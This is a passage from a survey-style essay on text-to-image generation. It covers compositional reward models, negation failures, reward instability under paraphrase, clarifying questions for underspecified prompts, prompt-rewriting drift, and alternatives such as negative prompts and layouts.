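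which gives 1 for the right number and 0.37 for one too many or too few. Finally, Qwen2.5-VL receives the detected positions and reasons step by step about whether each relation holds. It can distinguish "on" from "above", for instance, where a rule based on boxes would struggle. The total adds points for required conditions and subtracts points for unwanted ones.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward and several others, using the same 100,000 prompts about spatial arrangements and the same method, Flow-GRPO, for each. Their own benchmark, SpatRelBench, covers more complex arrangements, which way objects face, depth, and the placement of written text.

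| Training reward | GenEval overall | Position | Attribute binding | SpatRelBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| PickScore | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| ImageReward | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| SpatialReward | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

Training with PickScore barely improved the position score, while training with SpatialReward raised it from 0.28 to 0.98. A reward that checked the prompt word by word could not have produced this gain, so the generator must have learned which object goes where, at least for prompts of this kind.

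However, a reward could produce a large gain without splitting the prompt. UnifiedReward, which scores the whole image, raised the GenEval result by 22 points, compared with 28 for SpatialReward. The detectors also seem to matter more than the reasoning step. Removing the detectors lowered SpatialReward's GenEval result from 95.2% to 70.3%, while removing the step-by-step reasoning lowered it only to 94.2%. Using Qwen2.5-VL alone as the reward made the generator worse.

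The 0.95 score is a sign that the generator adapted to detectors. GenEval accepted at most 81% of the Gemini images that people considered correct (75.4 divided by 93.1), so a generator that made only faithful images in Gemini's style would score about 0.81. To reach 0.95, the images must be faithful and easy for a detector to recognise. SpatialReward's detectors differ from GenEval's, but a clear, separate object is easier for any of them to find. Specialised models also score SpatRelBench, so its results have the same weakness.

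Gains outside spatial tests were slight. The score on DPG, a benchmark of long and detailed prompts, rose from 83.96 to 84.08. The score on WISE, the test of world knowledge, rose from 0.45 to 0.46. The aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.23. The training did not obviously harm how the generator handles ordinary descriptions. But if the generator had become much better at combining words in general, scores on prompts full of objects and attributes should have risen more.

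### Starting from the structure

No model has to parse the prompt if the prompt is written from a known structure. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a scene graph, a diagram that links objects to their attributes and to one another. A language model turns the graph into a prompt, and a program turns the same graph into yes/no questions about objects, counts, attributes and relations. The reward is the average probability that LLaVA-v1.6 assigns to "yes". The language model can still make errors when it writes the prompt.

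Their method, CompGen, also arranges the training prompts by difficulty. With O objects, A attributes and R relations, difficulty is

O × max(1, A/O) × max(1, R/O)

Three objects with six attributes and three relations give a difficulty of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. A random search adds and removes parts of a graph until its difficulty falls in the desired range. Training gradually moves from easier to harder prompts.

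Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this way and also with VQAScore, which is based on LLaVA's answer to one question about the whole prompt. The table gives percentages on five benchmarks. The T2I-CompBench percentage covers only that benchmark's complex prompts.

| Training reward | GenEval | DPG | TIFA | T2I-CompBench | DSG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.1 | 62.2 | 78.7 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
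| One question about the whole prompt | 44.0 | 73.4 | 80.2 | 36.4 | 73.2 | 61.4 |
| CompGen's separate questions | 53.9 | 78.7 | 85.7 | 37.7 | 77.2 | 66.6 |

More than half of the average gain came from the single question. On GenEval, though, the single question added only two points and the separate questions added nearly ten more. GenEval requires every requested count, colour and position to be right. Splitting the prompt probably helps most there because the reward can then respond to an error in one atom without the rest of the prompt masking it.

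The order of the prompts may also explain part of the difference. When Wang and colleagues presented all difficulty levels at random throughout training, GenEval accuracy peaked at 52.1%, compared with 54.6% for the best schedule. The schedule therefore seems to matter less than the questions.

This is better evidence of learning meaning than Flow-GRPO's larger gain on GenEval. CompGen's reward uses no object detector, and its training prompts don't follow GenEval's templates, so the generator had less opportunity to adapt to the test. CompGen also improved scores on DPG's long prompts, where SpatialReward's result was flat. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an old, weak generator with a lot of room to improve. SimpleAR started at 78.5 on DPG and gained only 2.7 points with CompGen, and SpatialReward's generator started even higher, at 84.0.

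How much a generator learns also depends on which model answers the questions. When InstructBLIP replaced LLaVA-v1.6, CompGen's average gain fell from 11.7 points to 2.3, and GenEval did not improve. Asking separate questions gives the judge model more chances to catch only those errors it is able to detect.

The correct answer to every CompGen question is "yes", and GenEval has no prompts with negation, so training on either doesn't directly reward a generator for leaving out an object the prompt excludes. By contrast, SpatialReward subtracts points for unwanted objects and arrangements, and removing this penalty lowered its GenEval result from 95.2% to 90.5%. But SpatRelBench, like GenEval, has no category for negation, so results on these benchmarks don't show whether the penalty helps a generator handle prompts containing "no".

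## What this means for asking for an image in words

Two gaps can keep users from getting the image they want. The specification gap is the difference between the picture they want and the prompt they write. The measurement gap is the difference between what the prompt means and what a reward responds to. A reward that gives credit for a cup when the prompt excludes one has a measurement gap. If a user wanted an oak table but wrote only "a table with no cup on it", a picture of a glass table with nothing on it results from a specification gap, and even a perfect faithfulness reward should give it full marks.

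A better reward only measures more accurately whether an image matches the prompt. Suppose a user cares about three details the prompt leaves open, and the generator gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. Then (1/2)³, or one in eight, of the faithful images will suit the user. Using a perfect faithfulness reward to pick the best of many images doesn't improve these odds, because all the faithful images get the same score.

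### Leaving something out

Someone who needs an advertisement without children or a product photograph without logos can say so exactly, so if children or logos still appear, the error comes from the system rather than the prompt. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* measured how often generators comply. Each test has two prompts, such as "An ambulance is on the road" and "There is not an ambulance on the road", and the generator draws one image for each. CLIP, a question-answering model and an object detector then rate how clearly each image shows an ambulance, and the median of the three ratings is the score. These models also have trouble with negation, so the researchers limited its effect by asking them only about "an ambulance", never about "no ambulance".

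Write R⁺ for the score under the ordinary prompt and R⁻ for the score under the negated one. The generator's sensitivity to negation is

sensitivity = R⁺ − R⁻

which is 1 for perfect compliance and 0 if the negation has no effect. FLUX.2, an openly available generator, averaged 0.038 on about 152,000 pairs. The two scores also sort each pair into one of six categories:

| Category | R⁺ | R⁻ | Share of FLUX.2's pairs |
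|---|---|---|---|
| Success | at least 0.7 | at most 0.3 | 0.29% |
| Always present | at least 0.7 | at least 0.7 | 15.50% |
| Partly suppressed | at least 0.7 | between 0.3 and 0.7 | 12.09% |
| Always absent | at most 0.3 | at most 0.3 | 0.31% |
| Inverse | at most 0.3 | at least 0.7 | 0.00% |
| Weakly rendered | below 0.7, with no other label | any | 71.81% |

"Inverse" would mean that the generator drew the ambulance only when told not to. Very few pairs could have been classified as inverse, because R⁺ was below 0.3 in only about 0.6% of them. Human raters found this outcome in 3 of 600 pairs, so generators seem to ignore "not" much more often than they reverse it.

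The 600 pairs came from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, and three people rated each image. They judged the excluded concept to be visible in 87.3% of the images made from negated prompts. This figure appears to count any image with an average presence rating of 0.5 or more, so it includes some partial cases.

The automatic scores gave a very similar total, 85.3%, but they agreed poorly with people about individual pairs. Even with the partly suppressed and weakly rendered categories merged, the labels matched only 42% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

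κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.09, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 36% agreement. Most of the mismatch arose because the automatic scores put 502 of the 600 pairs in the merged category, while people called 283 of those "always present". CLIP's scores mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.63, so the median could reach 0.7 only if both other models scored at least 0.7. People also found more successes (6.2%) than the automatic scores did (0.5%). The shares in the table therefore depend heavily on the thresholds, and the human figure is the better guide, although the raters agreed only moderately.

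The gap between R⁺ and R⁻ came almost entirely from the question-answering model, whose scores fell by 0.09 to 0.16 on average under negation, while CLIP's fell by at most 0.004. So even if a developer correctly turned "no lamp" into a penalty for lamps, a reward based on CLIP would penalize a generator very little for including one.

The wording of the negation makes some difference. FLUX.2's sensitivity was 0.058 when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", and 0.027 when it used "no" or "not". Negated relations such as "not on the table" were hardest, at 0.022. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 on prompts where three open generators averaged 0.027, but people did not check its images.

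### The same request in different words

Users who want the same picture will describe it differently, and a good reward should treat their prompts alike. The clearest test of this comes from robotics, where developers also use vision-language models as rewards. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated robots using CLIP as the reward, with a short text such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" instead of a hand-written formula. This is appealing because the usual alternatives for real robots are laborious human labelling and brittle hand-made objectives, as *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) notes.

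In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, RoboRMBench, from 2,390 recordings of real robots, each labeled with how much progress the robot made. They paired the recordings with 21,673 verified paraphrases of the instructions, about nine per recording. The paraphrases change individual words, sentence structure, or the way the instruction describes the action and its goal. Because the recording stays the same, any change in a reward model's score must come from the wording.

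Rewording alone could change the verdict on identical behaviour from failure to success. This instability was widespread in both proprietary and open models and grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Reward models trained specifically on robot recordings were much more stable, so the problem is not inherent in using language to specify a goal. *GridWM-Judge* reports a similar problem in simple grid worlds, where harmless changes to the wording or the order of the evidence could alter a judge model's verdict.

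For image generators, such instability does the most harm when a system discards images that score below a fixed threshold. RoboRMBench's flips between success and failure are closer to that case than to ranking. Rankings can change too, at least in rewards for text. *reWordBench* (2025) found cases where changing a few words, but not the meaning, reversed a reward model's ranking of two answers.

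As a remedy, *reWordBench* also proposes penalising the reward model during training when it scores an input and its paraphrase differently. This made the model more robust even to kinds of change it had not trained on. Training CLIP models on Kamath and colleagues' hard positives did not extend robustness to new kinds of change in this way.

### What the prompt leaves open

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng et al., 2024) distinguishes ambiguous prompts, which have several meanings ("large horse painting"), from underspecified ones, which have a clear meaning but leave out information ("a breakfast plate"). People from different countries will picture different food on that plate. In both cases the generator has to decide what the prompt leaves open, and a reward that checks the image only against the prompt can't measure whether that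 decision matches what the user had in mind.

A prompt also implies details it doesn't state. If a fist squeezes a ripe tomato, juice should burst out. A checker that splits the prompt into its stated elements would test for the fist and the tomato but probably not for the juice.

*Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses T2I-CoReBench to test whether image generators include both the elements a prompt states and those it implies. The benchmark's 1,080 prompts average 170 tokens, and each has a list of yes/no questions, about 13,500 in all. Some prompts state up to 25 elements. Others require the generator to work out the result of an action, follow a procedure, or apply an unusual premise to several objects. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions for images from 28 generators, and the score is the percentage of "yes" answers. The researchers also had OpenAI's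 o3, a language model, work out the implied elements and write them into the prompt.

| Generator | Stated elements | Implied elements | Implied elements, prompt rewritten by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Krea-dev | 56.0 | 44.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.0 | 49.3 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 80.6 | 73.6 | 78.2 |
| GPT-Image | 79.8 | 69.0 | 79.9 |

These generators date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The stated and implied columns are also not perfectly comparable, because prompts that state everything usually contain more elements. If anything, this makes the low scores for implied elements more striking. The right answer to every question is "yes", as in CompGen, so the benchmark doesn't directly test exclusion.

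### Asking the user

No amount of reasoning can tell a generator which breakfast the user wants, but a question can. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question a as the improvement it is expected to bring:

V(a) = E[best expected result once the user has answered a] − best expected result now

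Suppose two cuisines are equally likely, and showing the right one is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0. Guessing yields 0.5 on average and asking yields 1, so asking is worth 0.5. If showing the right wood for the table is worth only 0.1, asking which of two equally likely woods to show is worth 0.05. For a furniture catalogue, the right wood might be worth 1 and the right cuisine 0.1.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model to ask valuable questions. They took long descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and had another model answer questions as the user would. The reward was the share of hidden details that ended up in the final prompt. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the share was about 14% both before and after training, so the model had learned to ask better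 questions, not just to guess better.

In a test with 76 people, each person saw a target picture, described it, and answered a model's questions for as long as they liked. Over 456 rounds, people answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained model and 4.9 from the untrained one. With the trained model, the final image also moved closer to the target, gaining 0.0160 in cosine similarity compared with 0.0085. Rounds with the trained model took 440 seconds instead of 534, but the questions and answers were longer, and people read and wrote more words in total. The gains in similarity are small, perhaps because the first prompts were already detailed, with a median of 74 words.

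Hahn and colleagues reported larger gains in tests with simulated users. On DesignBench, their set of 30 artistic scenes, VQAScore rose from 0.353 without questions to 0.955 after 15 questions from their best system. Human raters preferred an image from one of the three question-asking systems in more than 80% of cases, but choosing at random among those three and one ordinary generator would produce 75%. When judging content alone, raters ranked the ordinary generator's image first 21.5% of the time for ImageInWords, a set of realistic and cartoon images, and 12.7% for DesignBench, so on this measure questions made a clear difference mainly for DesignBench.

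Both studies gave the user a fixed target. People who start with only a rough idea may not know how to answer questions about what they want, although being asked might help them decide.

### Does rewriting repair understanding?

Many systems guess what the user wants instead of asking. *Lens* (2026), a text-to-image system, lets its prompt rewriter add reasonable visual details and instructs it not to ask questions. On T2I-CoReBench, this kind of rewriting raised Qwen-Image's score on logic puzzles from 41.1 to 85.1, but o3 had already solved the puzzles, so Qwen-Image only had to draw the answers.

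Comparing results before and after rewriting the prompt helps locate a failure. If the rewritten prompt works, the generator could draw the scene but had not inferred it from the original. If it still fails, the problem is in the drawing, as when a rewritten prompt explicitly asked for a car with square wheels and the wheels still came out round. Rewriting can also make the image less faithful to what the user stated. When Bagel reasoned about the prompt before drawing, its score for implied elements rose from 34.1 to 41.9, but its score for stated elements fell from 46.4 to 39.6.

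Which part of the system interprets a prompt matters little to a user who just wants a good picture, but it matters to developers who train on a reward. If they score each image against the rewritten prompt, the reward won't penalize the rewriter's mistakes. For example, if a user asks for four monkeys and the rewriter changes this to three, a picture of three monkeys gets a full score. Scoring against the user's original prompt avoids this.

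Automatic prompt rewriting made images less accurate in an experiment reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture in ten attempts with DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting each prompt. DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than DALL-E 2, but rewriting erased 58% of the improvement. GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the prompt's meaning.

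Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only about half of the full improvement. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to the better generator, which is harder when a rewriter changes those prompts without showing them the changes. The experiment took place in December 2023, and a current rewriter might do less damage. The result conflicts with T2I-CoReBench because a logic puzzle has one right answer that a language model can work out, whereas only the user could see the target picture.

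Developers know that rewriting a prompt can change what the user asked for. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes its rewriter as a translator of the user's intent and warns that long rewrites drift from that intent. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) tells its model not to add content unrelated to the prompt. In *Maestro* (2025), a language model sometimes judged a fantastical prompt illogical and changed it, so the system now checks each new prompt against the original. Some rewards override unusual requests in a similar way, but here the change happens before the image is generated.

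How strict such checks are depends on how they define drift. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) does not count a rewrite as drift if it drops a number without implying a different one, or drops a relation that remains plausible. A rewriter could turn "four monkeys" into "monkeys" and pass, even though it has removed the number that a counting test would check.

Training an image generator on rewritten prompts can make the rewriter's additions permanent. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied generators that learn from a critic, a vision-language model that finds an error in an image and writes a more explicit prompt. The critic expanded prompts from about 10 words to 22 to 25 words. In 59% to 74% of revisions, it added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested. When they told the critic to favour sunsets, the share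 of sunset images from one generator rose from 2.2% to more than 80%, even though the users' prompts stayed the same.

Their solution uses two versions of the critic's prompt that differ only in the error. For a picture with three monkeys instead of four, r describes four monkeys on a mossy log at sunset, and r′ describes three monkeys in the same scene. Write v(T) for the change that the generator would make to a noisy image under the user's prompt T. Training then aims for

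v(T) + λw[v(r) − v(r′)]

where λ and w set the strength of the correction. The log and the sunset are in both r and r′, so they largely cancel, and mainly the difference between four and three remains. This is much like subtracting a reward's score for a swapped prompt, applied to the generator's own predictions. Sunsets stayed below 4%, and the Soft-TIFA score on GenEval 2 rose by about 11 points for two generators and 1.9 for a third.

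### Other ways to specify a picture

Users can also avoid putting everything into one sentence. Each alternative helps with some operations more than others.

| Method | Helps most with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | implied elements | unrequested additions and changes of meaning |
| Separate negative prompt | excluding objects | excludes them from the whole picture |
| Layout or sketch | position, counting, attribute binding | the user has to draw |
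| Successive edits | attribute binding and other local errors | repeated work, and unwanted changes elsewhere |
| Checklist the user can inspect | any operation that the checker can judge | reading time, and errors by the checker |

A negative prompt is a second text field in which the user lists what should not appear. At each denoising step, the generator typically combines its predictions for the main prompt p and the negative prompt n:

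v = v(n) + s[v(p) − v(n)], with s greater than 1

This pushes the image away from whatever n describes. To exclude a cup, the user enters "cup", so the generator doesn't have to interpret "no". But the field can't easily express "no cup on the table, though one on the floor is fine". Entering "red cube" might also suppress a red sphere if the text encoder treats the phrase as a bag of words. The negation study tested negation only in ordinary prompts, so its results don't show how well this field works.

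A layout shows where objects go instead of describing it in words. A box labelled "red cube" to the left of one labelled "blue sphere" specifies both the objects' positions and which colour belongs to which object, and three boxes labelled "dog" specify the count. A layout also removes doubt about whether "left" means the viewer's left. Boxes help little with actions, such as one dog chasing another. A sketch can show more but takes longer to make.

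Editing lets the user correct one thing at a time, for example by asking for the left cube to be red, but it is difficult to keep everything else the same. *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026) uses a judge model to check whether a series of edits preserves the subject's identity and the layout and avoids unnecessary changes. If each edit had a 95% chance of leaving the rest of the picture intact, a series of ten edits would leave it intact only about 60% of the time.

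Checklists can help revise a prompt as well as judge the final image. *CRAFT* (2025) turns the request into yes/no questions and passes the ones the image fails, with explanations, to a language model that revises the prompt. However, its instructions let that model add new elements, and a list of required features won't reveal an unwanted one.

Showing the list to the user is another safeguard. Hahn and colleagues display an editable "belief graph" of possible objects, attributes and relations, with the probability their system assigns to each. A user who asked for a table with no cup on it could see that the system had recorded only "no cup" and correct it before the generator drew anything. The graph did not improve the questions, since the system that did not use it to choose questions did best on most measures. Of 143 regular users of image generators, 53% thought a graph of objects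 was likely or very likely to help them, compared with 60% for clarifying questions.

### What the user wrote or what the user meant

On one view, an image generator is a tool and should do what the user wrote. Literal behaviour is predictable, so people can learn which words produce which results, as DALL-E 3's users did. It also lets people get unusual pictures. A user who asks for a dog with five legs may be illustrating a story, and a system that corrects apparent mistakes will make that picture very hard to get.

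On the opposing view, people never write down everything they mean, and a good assistant fills in the rest. Pranav M R and colleagues compare a complete prompt to Borges's map that grew as large as the empire it showed. Every picture of a table needs some material, lighting and background, so a generator can't be purely literal. A picture of a tomato squeezed in a fist without any juice would match the prompt's words but still look wrong to nearly everyone.

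The two views conflict mainly when a system's inference contradicts the prompt, and the literal view is stronger there. If a system draws a glass table and the user wanted oak, adding one word will probably fix it. But if the user asks for a table with five legs and the system "corrects" this to four, repeating the request may produce the same result. Systems can reasonably choose whatever the prompt leaves open, preferably where the user can see and change the choice, but they should follow what it states. Ambiguous phrases such as "a man with a dog on his left" are harder because the system has to interpret them before it can follow them, and a short question may be worth the interruption.

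Rewards also need to separate faithfulness to the request from taste. For very short requests, *Draw and Tell* (2026) instructs a judge model to credit "sensible and rich choices for what was left unspecified". In its example, where the request was just "water", the judge gave a close-up of a splashing droplet 8 out of 10 and a plain rippled surface 6, calling the surface "correct but generic". That is a reasonable way to compare two systems, but both pictures show water, so the two-point difference measures taste. A generator trained on such a score would learn to draw splashes for everyone who asked for water, including people who wanted a calm surface.
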